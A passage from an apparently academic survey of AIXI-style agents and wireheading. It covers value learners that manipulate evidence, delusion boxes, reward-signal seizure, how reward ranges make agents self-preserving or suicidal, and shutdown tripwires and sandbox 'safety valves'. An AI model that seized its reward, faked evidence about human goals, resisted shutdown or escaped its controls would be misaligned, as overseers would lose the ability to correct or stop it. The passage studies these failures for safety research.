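Dewey's second agent, the value learner, addresses the need to know the function in advance. The designer supplies a pool of possible utility functions and a rule for what counts as evidence about them. The agent then chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{h} P_1(h \mid h_{<t}\,a_t) \sum_{u} P_2(u \mid h)\; u(h),$$

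where $P_1$ is its probability for a history and $P_2(u \mid h)$ is the probability that $u$ is the right function, given everything in that history. According to the abstract of an earlier draft, which Tyler (2011) posted to a discussion group, the conditions a designer has to meet are in some ways less demanding for value learners than for other designs.

The later forum post *Value learners and wireheading* illustrates the formula with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to someone who is equally likely to be at home or at work. A correct delivery is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and asking where the person is subtracts 0.1. If the drone flies home without asking, its expected utility is 0.5. If it asks first, its expected utility is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, because $P_2$ depends on the complete history, which includes the answer. A drone that evaluated the plan with its present beliefs would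 value a delivery to either destination at 0.5 and the plan at 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so it would never ask.

The same post points out that the value learner is the fixed-utility agent in another notation. The inner sum depends only on $h$, so one can write it as $\bar u(h)$ and substitute it into Dewey's first formula. The designer has still chosen one utility function over histories in advance, and that function depends on the evidence rule $P_2$.

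A bad evidence rule gives the agent a reason to manipulate the evidence. Suppose the agent considers two goals equally likely. It can fully achieve the easy one, for a utility of 1, but can get only 0.2 on the hard one. If it asks honestly which goal is correct, its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. But if the rule accepts the answer "the easy one" even when the agent has forced someone to give it, the agent can get 1 by forcing that answer. To test for this problem, the post proposes checking whether the agent would gain by pressing a "magic button" that rewrites human brains.

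Dewey's condition is that $P_2$ behaves like a proper probability. Whatever the agent does, its current probability for each goal must then equal the average of the probabilities it expects to hold later, so it cannot deliberately make one goal more likely. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, establishes when such manipulation becomes a problem and constructs an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. *Value learners and wireheading* suggests that the agent could predict changes in its goals with a model that leaves out its own influence on them. The post itself calls this "a sort of weird doublethink".

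Approximation causes a further problem. Suppose a value learner can calculate only $N$ steps ahead. At the next step it will look one step beyond its present horizon, and may give up utility inside that horizon to gain more in the extra step. By its present calculation this is a loss, so it has a reason to modify itself to look only $N-1$ steps ahead next time, then $N-2$, and so on.

### False observations

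AlexMennen's *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, a 2012 reply to Heinisch, objects that a utility function of the history can still reward an illusion. Suppose a delivery robot's utility is 1 if its camera shows the parcel on the doorstep at the end, and 0 otherwise. Honest delivery succeeds with probability 0.9, so its expected utility is 0.9. If the robot instead holds a photograph of a delivered parcel in front of the lens, the camera is certain to show the parcel, and the expected utility is 1.

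The history also contains the robot's actions, so the designer could subtract utility for holding up a photograph. But the robot might then change the camera's software or persuade a passer-by to hold the picture. AlexMennen argues that the agent would exploit any gap in such a list of penalties, and nobody knows how to write a complete one.

But the history contains enough information to tell some illusions from the truth. If the robot remembers holding up the photograph, it can infer that the picture gives no information about the parcel. The utility function can therefore score what the picture and the remembered actions together imply about the parcel, instead of the picture itself.

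### Hibbard's model-based utility

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turns this idea into a two-step definition. He starts from how people judge things they cannot see. For example, he believes that his dogs, who are in another room, are resting and reasonably happy. He cares about their happiness and evaluates it using a mental model he built from observations.

First, the agent infers a model of its environment. It looks for the program that best balances a good fit with a short description:

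$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_{q}\; P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q).$$

$P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that program $q$ would produce the observed history. For example, a program that ignores actions and prints 1 with probability 0.8 gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. The prior $\rho(q)$ is $2^{-|q|}$, where $|q|$ is the program's length.

Second, the agent computes utility from the model's internal states. Let $q_0 = \lambda(h)$, and let $z$ be a possible sequence of the model's states. Then

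$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h, z).$$

The agent does not observe $z$, so it averages over the possibilities that the history leaves open.

One of Hibbard's two examples has an environment with a hidden on/off variable $s$, which takes a new random value every fourth step and keeps it in between. The agent receives one on/off observation $o$, which normally equals $s$. If the agent switches on a simple delusion box, $o$ takes whatever value the agent chooses. At each step the agent also bets on the next value of $s$.

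During an initial training period, the agent's only aim is to learn the environment. It notices that $o$ keeps the same value for four steps at a time. When it switches the box on for a step or two and then off again, $o$ returns to its old value. Something other than $o$ must have stored that value, so the agent's model needs a separate variable for $s$.

After training, the agent switches to its permanent utility function, which is 1 when the bet was right and 0 otherwise. The designer did not know the model in advance, so they wrote the function using the description "the environment variable that is observed", which matches $s$ in the learned model.

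With the box off, the agent is certain to win three of every four bets and has an even chance of winning the remaining one, so it averages 3.5/4 = 0.875. With the box on, it no longer learns the new values of $s$ and can only guess, so it averages 0.5. An agent whose utility compared the bet with $o$ would leave the box on, because it could make $o$ show whatever it had bet on.

| | Bet compared with the observation $o$ | Bet compared with $s$ in the model |
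|---|---|---|
| Box off | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Box on all the time | 1 | 0.5 |

The example rules out permanent use of the box but not occasional use. Once the agent has seen a new value of $s$, it knows the next three, so it could turn the box on until the next random draw without losing a bet.

Hibbard's other example avoids this problem because observations are always useful in it. Three variables run through a fixed cycle, but at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them flips. The agent has to match a variable $r$ that it never observes directly, and which repeats the value that the observable $s$ had one step earlier. The agent can always work out $r$ with the box off, but with the box on, the unseen flips accumulate, and its best guess is right about 96% of the time after 7 steps and 72% after 70.

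Hibbard concedes that the effect depends on uncertainty. In a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs observations, so it has no reason to keep them accurate. He also says that his argument consists of examples and does not prove that any broad class of agents avoids delusion.

The method relies on an accurate model. The flips might by coincidence occur mostly when the agent takes a certain action, and the agent could then wrongly learn that its action causes them. Hibbard considers this very unlikely after long training, but infinitely many such coincidences are possible. In his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014), he also warns that errors in the environment model cause errors in the utility function. An agent that mistakes a mannequin for a patient will care for the mannequin, and more planning ability will not correct the mistake.

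The designer's description may also match nothing in the model, or several things. Hibbard gives the example of a utility of 1 when "John Smith" is healthy, which works only if the agent can find both the person and his health in what it has learned. He expects this to be feasible in the physical world, where designers know something about what exists, and impossible in environments they know nothing about. He does not think reward solves the problem in those environments. If the designer can rely on the environment to signal what the agent should do, he argues, the designer already knows something significant about it.

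### Changes to the utility function

Hibbard proves that his agent, though able to rewrite itself, will not replace its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy. The agent compares all policies by its current utility function, and its current policy already takes the best actions by that standard at every future step, so no replacement can score strictly higher. The proof assumes a constant discount rate, an environment that cannot read or write the agent's program, and an agent that changes itself only for a strict improvement. The proof applies to any utility function, model-based or not.

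The result depends on which utility function the agent uses to evaluate the future. Heinisch imagines a screen that shows the agent its current utility function, which may change over time, and describes three agents. The first maximizes the function currently displayed and plans as if it would never change. The second scores each step by the function that will be displayed at that step. The third scores everything by the final function.

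She then offers each agent a trade, the "Simpleton Gambit" that Orseau and Ring had devised. The agent receives a function that gives maximal utility to everything, but it becomes a simpleton that always takes the same action. Suppose ten steps remain and the agent expects 0.6 per step under its present function. The agent that scores each step by the function it has at that step expects a total of 6 if it refuses and 10 if it accepts, so it accepts. The agent that uses the final function always accepts. Heinisch preferred the step-by-step agent in her post, but in the comments she agreed that it would probably accept such a trade.

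A commenter proposed a fourth design, an agent that judges the future by its present utility function and foresees that its later self will use a different one. An example from another comment thread shows why foresight matters. An agent chooses A or B twice. Its present function gives 10 for AA, −1 for AB, 0 for BA and 1 for BB. Between the choices, a program will swap the values of AA and AB. An agent that ignores the coming change starts with A, expecting AA. Its later self then chooses B, and the result is worth −1 by the original function. An agent that foresees the change starts with B, knowing that its later self will choose B again, and gets 1.

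*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) formally defines agents much like these. A hedonistic agent scores the future by its future utility functions. Ignorant and realistic agents both use their present utility function, but only the realistic agent foresees self-modification.

### Scoring programs

AlexMennen proposed a more direct way around false observations. In AIXI's mixture, a program together with the agent's actions determines everything that happens, including what the agent cannot see. The utility function should therefore take the program and the actions as its input. To make room for it, AlexMennen writes out $\xi$ as a sum over programs and moves the sum of rewards inside, where a utility function can replace it:

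$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,o_{1:m}} u(q, a_{1:m})\; 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

As before, $U$ is the universal computer and $\ell(q)$ is the length of program $q$. For the delivery robot, $u$ is 1 if the parcel reaches the doorstep in the world that $q$ computes. Holding up the photograph makes the camera show a parcel in every program, but the parcel never arrives. Holding up the photograph therefore now has value 0, and honest delivery has value 0.9.

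The utility function needs to be bounded above and below. Infinitely many programs can produce the same finite history, and each may now have its own utility, so the sum can diverge even with finitely many histories. AlexMennen assumes bounded utility throughout.

An agent with bounded utility can still go wrong if its lifetime is endless. In the post's example, as in the earlier choice between waiting and collecting, acting later always gives slightly more utility, so the agent never acts and gets 0. AlexMennen proposes requiring that when action sequences match a given sequence for longer and longer, their utilities approach that sequence's utility. The example violates this requirement because the utilities of acting later and later approach 1, while waiting forever has utility 0. Even without the requirement, the agent can choose a policy at the start that is within a tiny margin of the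 best possible value and follow it forever.

AlexMennen writes that this design has no danger of wireheading, and that $u$ only has to compute everything that happens in a given program and decide how desirable it is. The first claim is right if such a function exists, but writing one requires a way to recognize a parcel, or a happy person, in the working memory of an arbitrary program.

### Programs without a common vocabulary

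Suppose a parcel has to travel from position 0 to position 7. Program A stores its position, and program B stores the distance left, which starts at 7 and counts down to 0. Both print the same percepts for the same actions, so the agent can never learn from experience which program is running. A utility function that checks for a 7 in memory favors delivering the parcel under program A and leaving it at the start under program B. If the programs have the same length, each outcome has an expected utility of 1/2, and the agent is indifferent between them.

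A utility function that handled both A and B would still have to assign a number to every other program, because the mixture contains them all. Some represent a parcel as a pattern of atoms and others as a pattern in a field. Still others print a stored list of percepts and contain nothing that corresponds to a parcel.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied a related problem. An ontology here is the set of things and states that an agent's model of the world contains. If an agent has a goal in terms of one ontology and then adopts a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined, and de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent schooled in classical physics that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it moves to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined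 objects and may not appear in the model at all.

De Blanc observes that AIXI avoids the crisis because its goal refers only to percepts, and the set of possible percept sequences stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe about the world. This is an important advantage of putting the reward in the percept, since every program in the mixture has to print a reward in the same format. De Blanc still finds the approach unsatisfactory because the reward is only a proxy for the changes designers want in the world, and the agent may try to manipulate the system that produces the reward.

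His alternative is to translate the goal. Let $O_0$ be the old ontology, on which the designer defined the utility function $u$, and $O_1$ the new one. He looks for a map $\phi$ that turns each state of $O_1$ into a probability distribution over states of $O_0$. The utility of a state of $O_1$ is then the average of $u$ over that distribution. To find $\phi$, he adds a map in the other direction and chooses the two maps so that each model, translated through them, predicts the other's transitions and observations as closely as possible. He measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

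He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. A simple search program, run ten times from random starting points, produced a map that matches each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the second cell with the old second and the fourth with the old third. It matches the middle cell with the old second or third cell with about equal probability. The translated goal gives 1 to the right end and 0 elsewhere, as one would expect.

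Other goals translate less neatly. If the four old cells were worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the same map would make the five new ones worth 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. A step near the middle would be worth half as much as a step at either end, although nothing about the corridor gives a reason for the difference. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It is too slow for large ontologies and covers only models with finitely many states and the same sensors and actions.

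Hibbard's descriptions similarly identify a variable by its role in the model rather than its place in memory. His agent needs a match in only one model at a time, and his examples use a small language of on/off variables. AIXI gives weight to all programs from the start, so a designer using de Blanc's method would need a translation for every program before switching the agent on. De Blanc recommends translating in advance, but has in mind a family of models that the programmer can specify concisely.

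Even a utility function that covered every program might not cover the real world. A commenter on *Save the princess a tale of AIXI and utility*, a later forum post, notes that such proposals work under AIXI's literal assumptions, which are an uncomputable agent, a computable environment, and a utility function that concerns only the environment. A real agent would probably live in a world at least as complex as itself, so the true environment might not be among its hypotheses. The agent could still predict its percepts well, but its utility function would score worlds other than its own.

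## How shifting the reward range changes behavior (2015–2016)

Adding 5 to every reward can change AIXI's actions, although multiplying every reward by 10 does not. In reinforcement learning, neither change normally matters. For example, a chess player who earns 10 for a win and 0 otherwise should play the same moves as one who earns 1 and 0, or 6 and 5. Adding a constant can matter for AIXI because the probabilities it assigns to possible next percepts can sum to less than 1, and the shortfall is the chance that no further percept comes.

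### When the scale does not matter

Suppose a designer replaces every reward $r$ with $ar + b$, where $a$ is a positive number. (The letter $a$ without a subscript is this factor, not an action.) Substituting the new rewards into the value function gives

$$V^{\pi}_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \frac{\gamma_k}{\Gamma_t} \sum_{e_{t:k}} \nu(e_{t:k} \mid h_{<t}\,a_{t:k})\,(a r_k + b) = a\,V^{\pi}_{\nu} + b\,S^{\pi}_{\nu},$$

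$$S^{\pi}_{\nu} = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \frac{\gamma_k}{\Gamma_t} \Big[\sum_{e_{t:k}} \nu(e_{t:k} \mid h_{<t}\,a_{t:k})\Big].$$

The bracket in $S$ is the total probability of all percept sequences that reach step $k$. If the environment always returns a percept, this total is 1. The normalized discount weights also sum to 1, so $S$ is 1 and the new value is $aV + b$ for every policy, which keeps the policies in the same order. For example, if two delivery routes have values 0.95 and 0.96, replacing $r$ with $10r + 5$ changes these to 14.5 and 14.6, and the robot still takes the same route.

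In 2015, Leike and Hutter justified limiting rewards to the range from 0 to 1 by noting that rescaling and shifting bounded rewards does not change the optimal policies if the environment is a measure, meaning that its probabilities always add up to 1. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), repeats the argument and concludes that in this sense the limit is "not very restrictive".

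AIXI does not meet the condition because its mixture $\xi$ is only a semimeasure, as Leike and Hutter point out in the same paper. The argument therefore does not cover AIXI, the agent they were studying.

### A shift pays or charges for survival

For a semimeasure, the bracketed term in $S$ is the probability that percepts are still arriving at step $k$. $S$ is therefore a discounted measure of survival between 0 and 1, and it is lower for a dangerous policy than for a safe one.

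If $b$ is 0, the new value is just $aV$, so rescaling alone never changes a choice. A positive $b$ pays the agent for every step it survives, and a negative $b$ charges it. A shift can therefore reverse the order of two policies only if they differ in survival. With the new rewards, the agent prefers policy 1 to policy 2 when

$$V_1 - V_2 > \frac{b}{a}\,(S_2 - S_1).$$

The perilous environment of Wyeth and Hutter, where action 1 safely pays 1 and action 2 pays 2 if the agent survives a one-half chance of ending, makes this easy to calculate. The discount weights are again 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. An agent that always takes action 1 survives for certain, so its $S$ is 1. An agent that always takes action 2 has a survival chance of 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second and 1/8 at the third, so

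$$S = \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14 + \tfrac18\cdot\tfrac18 + \dots = \tfrac13.$$

A shift by $b$ therefore turns the values of 1 and 2/3 into $1 + b$ and $(2+b)/3$, and the second is larger when $b$ is below −1/2. No plan that mixes the actions does better than both, because an agent that has survived a step faces the same choice again.

| Change to the rewards | Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Value of always 1 | Value of always 2 |
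|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | 2 and 3 | 2 | 1 |
| None | 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Divide by 2 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Subtract 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Subtract 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Subtract 3 | −2 and −1 | −2 | −0.33 |

The usual convention keeps rewards between 0 and 1, so a designer who starts with rewards of 1 and 2 has to convert them. Dividing by 2 and subtracting 1 both work, but the agent plays safe if the designer divides and takes a one-half chance of ending at every step if the designer subtracts. Normalizing rewards can therefore change behavior, even though no reward is negative before or after.

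Shifting the reward range upward makes the agent more careful. Suppose rewards range from $b$ to $b + 1$, and the agent can either receive the lowest reward forever in complete safety or receive the highest reward at some risk of death. The risky policy is better only if its survival $S$ exceeds $b/(b+1)$. This threshold is 0 when $b = 0$, so any chance of survival is enough, and it rises to 0.5 when $b = 1$ and 0.9 when $b = 9$.

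The same calculation applies to Hutter's expectation that AIXI would not seize its reward signal if this endangered its survival. If the agent receives 0.5 per step for honest work and 1 after seizure, seizure is worthwhile only if it preserves more than half of the expected percepts. If the designer adds 4 to every reward, these rewards become 4.5 and 5, and seizure has to preserve more than 90%. An upward shift therefore makes the agent less willing to attempt a dangerous seizure. It has no effect when seizure is safe, and it also gives the agent a stronger reason to resist being switched off.

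### Death as a state with reward 0

In 2016, Martin and colleagues interpreted a semimeasure's missing probability as the agent's chance of death. They did so because a policy acts only on histories that end with a percept, so the agent can't act again if the environment returns none. The definition is general because any sequence of death probabilities corresponds to some semimeasure.

Martin and colleagues compare this with a more familiar model, in which death is a state that the agent can enter but never leave. Once there, it receives the same percept $e^d$ at every step, whatever it does. The reward in this percept affects the agent's choices, but the observation does not.

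Their Theorem 5 connects the two models. For any environment $\mu$, one can construct an environment $\mu'$ as follows:

1. Add the death percept $e^d$, with reward 0, to the set of possible percepts.
2. Leave the probabilities of all other percepts unchanged.
3. Give $e^d$ the missing probability $L_\mu(h_{<t}\,a_t)$.
4. After $e^d$ has arrived once, give it probability 1 at every later step.

The probabilities in $\mu'$ always sum to 1. Every policy has the same value in $\mu'$ as in $\mu$, because the futures that $\mu'$ adds contribute only rewards of 0. An agent whose beliefs form a semimeasure therefore acts as if death were a permanent state with reward 0, although its definition never specifies that reward. Martin and colleagues conclude that an agent can reason effectively about death without representing it explicitly.

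The theorem also explains why the ordinary argument fails. Shifting all rewards in $\mu'$, including the reward for death, would leave every choice unchanged, but in $\mu$ the designer shifts only the living agent's rewards, and the reward for death stays at 0. Adding $b$ to the living agent's rewards therefore has the same effect on choices as leaving them alone and setting the reward for death to $-b$. In the perilous environment, subtracting 1 is equivalent to giving a dead agent a reward of 1 per step, the same reward a living agent gets from the safe action.

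AIXI's missing probability may have little to do with actual danger. A program that models a crushed robot might stop printing percepts, but it might also print black camera images with some reward forever, and then no probability is missing. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with danger, and suggest that the missing probability could instead represent ignorance.

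### Agents that avoid death and agents that seek it

Martin and colleagues first consider AIμ and allow the true environment $\mu$ itself to end. They assume that the agent always has at least one action with a nonzero value. An action that leads to certain, immediate death has value 0 because no reward follows.

If rewards are never negative, no action has a value below death's value of 0, and by assumption at least one has a positive value, so the agent avoids the fatal action (Theorem 7). If all rewards are negative, every action that keeps the agent alive has a negative value, so the agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available (Theorem 8). The paper describes this as a change from "dogmatically self-preserving" to suicidal. Death is the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0.

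The second theorem needs strictly negative rewards. If 0 is a possible reward, an agent that can receive it at every step is indifferent between living and dying. If rewards can be negative or positive, as in a range from −1 to 1, neither theorem applies, and the agent prefers death only when it expects more punishment than reward.

Theorem 7 covers only death that is certain and immediate. The agent with rewards of 0 and 1 in the perilous environment satisfies the theorem's conditions, yet repeatedly takes a one-half chance of dying. An agent can also choose certain death one step later, as in an environment that Leike and Hutter had constructed for another purpose. One action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other gives a small reward, such as 0.1, and then 0 forever. With the discount weights from the perilous environment, the first action has value 0.5 and the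 second 0.05, so the agent chooses to die. If the designer adds more than 0.9 to every reward, the agent chooses to live.

Hutter's 2005 value function ignores histories that end, so the reward of 1 has no value in this environment, and the agent accepts 0.1 even if the rewards are not shifted. Whether the agent avoids death therefore depends on how its designer defines value as well as on the reward range.

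### Why AIXI comes to believe it is safe

AIXI does not know the true chance of death and has to estimate it from $\xi$. If the true environment is safe, so that percepts never stop, the estimate along the agent's actual history tends to 0 with probability 1 (Theorem 9). Surprisingly, the estimate also tends to 0 in a dangerous environment, for as long as the agent survives.

The proof compares the true environment $\mu$ with a safe version of it, $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, which Martin and colleagues obtain by Solomonoff's rescaling. In $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ the possible percepts keep their relative probabilities, but the agent always receives one. Whenever the agent survives a step on which $\mu$ gave it some chance of dying, $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ gave the percept a higher probability than $\mu$ did. The ratio of the agent's belief in $\mu$ to its belief in $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ therefore never rises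 (Theorem 10). Only the agent's death would count as evidence for $\mu$, and the agent can't learn from that. Theorem 11 shows that if $\mu$ is computable, AIXI's estimate of its chance of death goes to 0 along its history.

In a simple case, an agent in the perilous environment starts with two hypotheses, the true one and its safe version, and considers them equally likely. Each time it takes action 2 and survives, the odds of the true hypothesis halve.

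| Times the agent has survived action 2 | Its belief in the true environment | Its estimate of the chance of dying next time | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 17% | 50% |
| 5 | 1/33 | 1.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | 0.05% | 50% |

With the original rewards of 1 and 2, AIμ would always take action 1. The learning agent values always taking action 2 at $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23 + \tfrac12\cdot 2$, or about 1.33, so it begins with action 2, the dangerous one. Each time it survives, it values this choice more highly. Only about one such agent in a thousand survives ten times, and that agent is almost certain that the action is harmless.

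AIXI considers far more than two hypotheses and gives more initial weight to those with shorter descriptions. If the safe version takes 10 more bits to describe than the true environment, it starts with about a thousandth of the true environment's weight, and ten survivals are enough to make the two weights equal.

Beliefs about actions that the agent never takes do not change in this way. Martin and colleagues describe an environment in which one action is always safe and the other, jumping off a cliff, is always fatal. AIXI with nonnegative rewards never jumps if it believes this. As long as it doesn't jump, the true environment and its safe version predict the same percepts, so AIXI never gets evidence for one over the other and may continue to believe that a jump would kill it. It becomes certain that it will go on living, but it would have to take risks and survive them to become convinced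 that it is immortal.

### The reward range as a tripwire

Martin and colleagues suggest their results may help with the shutdown problem, in which an intelligent agent may resist being switched off because it can't pursue its goal afterwards. They tentatively propose giving the agent a reward range that makes death attractive. Until the agent can end its own percepts, its chance of survival is the same whatever it does, so the shift does not affect how it does its work. Once it can destroy itself, it has a reason to do so instead of improving itself further toward superintelligence.

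Other proposals for such a tripwire require the designer to specify a condition that the agent must not violate, and a sufficiently intelligent agent might find a way around it. This tripwire needs no such condition, because the agent seeks its own destruction. Martin and colleagues add that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

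The range has to end well below 0 for the proposal to work. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 0, the agent averages −0.3 per step at its work, and escaping to its off-switch takes several steps at a reward of −1. With geometric discounting at 0.95, the attempt is worthwhile if it takes at most 6 steps. For an agent that averages −0.01, even a one-step attempt is not worthwhile. The better an agent does its job, the less it gains from dying, so the tripwire is weakest for the most capable agents. An agent that seized its reward signal and set it to 0 would have no reason to die. If the range is −2 to −1 instead, an agent that averages −1.01 finds an attempt at −2 per step worthwhile if it takes at most 13 steps, and even an agent that has seized its signal and set it to −1 prefers death.

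But a lower range also makes the agent more willing to use drastic means to end its percepts. AIXI values a quiet shutdown and an explosion that destroys the building equally if both end its percepts at the same step, and it prefers the explosion if that is one step faster. The agent would also have a reason to make a restart impossible, because in AIXI's model an agent that people switch off and later restart simply receives its next percept.

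A death-seeking AIXI that survives several attempts to die will conclude from its survival that the method does not work, even if each attempt still has a one-half chance of success. It may then try another method, which could be more destructive.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, develop the idea without relying on AIXI. They propose giving an AI shutdown as its only final goal and blocking shutdown with barriers that it can overcome only with a dangerous capability. For instance, the shutdown button could be in a safe that can be opened only by cracking its codes. The AI does useful work in exchange for access to the safe, and if it learns to hack, it uses that skill to shut itself down.

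One reason they give for this goal is that an AI that achieves it takes no further action. An AI that has made a thousand paperclips can always use more resources to check that it made them, but one that has shut down can't. They suggest that designers could train the goal by rewarding an agent whenever it presses a shutdown button. But the agent might come to care about the button itself and disable the mechanism behind it, so that it can press the button without shutting down. They mention the negative rewards of Martin and colleagues as a possible way to build the goal in more deeply.

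Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that such an AI could still be dangerous in several ways. It might destroy many people along with itself. If it regards its copies as part of itself, it might try to destroy those too. Training might teach it to shut down as many times as possible, which would require someone or something to keep restarting it. They also consider the objection that it would manipulate people into shutting it down, but think this is less serious than it seems.

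Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes two nested sandboxes, which are enclosures that limit what a program can reach. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, with a fast and reliable shutdown button just outside it. Any capability that worries the designers should give the AI a quick way out of the inner sandbox. For example, visiting a certain website once could open it, so an AI with unrestricted internet access would use that access to shut down.

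It is difficult to anticipate every dangerous capability. An AI that could manipulate people through its text interface but could not leave the inner sandbox would be dangerous but would keep running. Conitzer also warns that the AI might delay its shutdown while it changes the world to make the shutdown more certain to succeed, or create other AI systems to check that it had worked. People might respond to a shutdown by restarting the system with stronger barriers, which would defeat the purpose. Or they might come to depend on an AI that works well for years and then finds the way out.

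Conitzer's suggestion of a preferred way to shut down addresses how the agent dies, which a reward range can't specify. Theorem 8 establishes only that the agent will seek death. A designer who wants a harmless death has to make the harmless way the easiest one or describe it in the agent's goal, which brings back the need for an explicit specification. The theorem also concerns an idealized agent that knows its environment, and Martin and colleagues caution that agents people can actually build may behave differently. Conitzer gives the example of a present-day language model trained to complete every objective, which might postpone its shutdown to finish its other task first.

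### Setting the value of death, or removing it

A designer who does not want the reward range to determine the agent's attitude to death can state that attitude separately. Martin and colleagues note that the implicit reward of 0 remains fixed unless one adds a death state to the model and sets its reward explicitly. If $d$ is the reward per step after death, the value of a policy becomes

$$V^{\pi}_{d} = V^{\pi}_{\nu} + d\,(1 - S^{\pi}_{\nu}).$$

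The extra term gives the agent reward $d$ for the discounted share of the future that it does not live to see. The designer still has to choose $d$, but can now shift or rescale all the rewards, including $d$, without accidentally changing any of the agent's choices. In the perilous environment with rewards of 1 and 2, always taking action 2 has the value $2/3 + 2d/3$, so the agent takes the risk if $d$ exceeds 1/2. This is the same threshold as before, with the opposite sign.

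The choice of $d$ affects how easily the value can be computed. If $d$ is higher than some of the ordinary rewards, dying is better than receiving those rewards, just as it is better than a negative reward when $d$ is 0. In both cases, the value can't in general be approximated from below, as AIXItl and the computability results of Leike and Hutter require.

Solomonoff's rescaling removes the missing probability instead. For a sequence $x$ and a possible next symbol $y$, it sets

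$$\nu_{\text{norm}}(xy) = \nu_{\text{norm}}(x)\,\frac{\nu(xy)}{\sum_z \nu(xz)}.$$

In the perilous environment, action 2 then gives a reward of 2 at every step, and the percepts never end. Its value is 2, compared with 1 for action 1, and adding $b$ to both values doesn't change which is higher. The agent therefore always chooses action 2, which would probably kill it within a few steps.

Applied to AIXI's mixture, the rescaling makes the agent judge each action only by the hypotheses in which percepts continue. For example, the mixture might give jumping off the cliff a 99% chance of death and a 1% chance of landing somewhere with reward 1 forever, while the safe path gives reward 0.5. Ordinary AIXI values the jump at 0.01 and stays on the path, but the rescaled agent values it at 1 and jumps.

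Rescaling has little effect on the computability of the probabilities that the agent uses to plan. According to Leike and Hutter, the conditional probabilities of Solomonoff's mixture are limit-computable both with and without rescaling. If one instead removes every program that ever stops printing, the resulting mixture is no longer limit-computable.

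## Treating reward as evidence about the goal (2016–2021)

An agent with a utility function instead of a reward has no reward signal to seize, but its designer must specify the goal in advance. From 2016 on, Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and several colleagues looked for a compromise. Their agents still receive rewards, so people can direct them by rewarding good results. The agents treat each reward as evidence about a goal they do not know, much as Dewey's value learners do. However, an agent that can fake its rewards can also fake this evidence.

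### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, separate two signals that AIXI's definition treats as one. A principal, the person or program that judges the agent, has a true utility function $u^*$ over states of the world. In state $s$, the principal sends the inner reward $\check r = u^*(s)$. The agent receives only the observed reward $r = d_s(\check r)$, where $d_s$, a version of Ring and Orseau's delusion function, describes what the agent's sensors do to the signal in state $s$. If the sensors are intact, $r$ equals $\check r$. If the agent has rewired them to always show 1, $r$ is 1 whatever $\check r$ is.

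The agent has two sets of beliefs. $B$ concerns what will happen: $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability of observing reward $r$ there. $C$ concerns the goal, and gives each candidate utility function $u$ a prior probability $C(u)$. After observing reward $r$ in state $s$, the agent keeps only the candidates with $u(s) = r$ and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, which gives $C(u \mid s, r)$. The value of an action is

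$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s) \sum_{u} u(s)\,C(u \mid s,r).$$

The agent predicts a state and a reward, works out what it would then believe about the goal, and uses those beliefs to score the state.

Every candidate consistent with the observation assigns exactly $r$ to the state, so the average of $u(s)$ is $r$, and $V(a)$ is the expected observed reward. With no other change, an agent that maximizes $V(a)$ over all actions therefore behaves exactly like a reward maximizer.

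Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict the agent to consistent actions. An action is consistent if, in every state $s$ that it might lead to and for every reward $r$,

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s).$$

The left side is the probability that the sensors will show $r$. The right side is the probability that the true goal assigns $r$ to the state, which is the total prior probability of the candidates with $u(s) = r$. With intact sensors the two should agree. With sensors stuck at 1, $B(1 \mid s)$ is 1, but $C(1 \mid s)$ is lower unless every candidate gives that state a utility of 1.

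Substituting the condition into the agent's expected later beliefs gives

$$\sum_r B(r \mid s)\,C(u \mid s,r) = \sum_r C(r \mid s)\,\frac{C(u)\,[u(s)=r]}{C(r \mid s)} = C(u),$$

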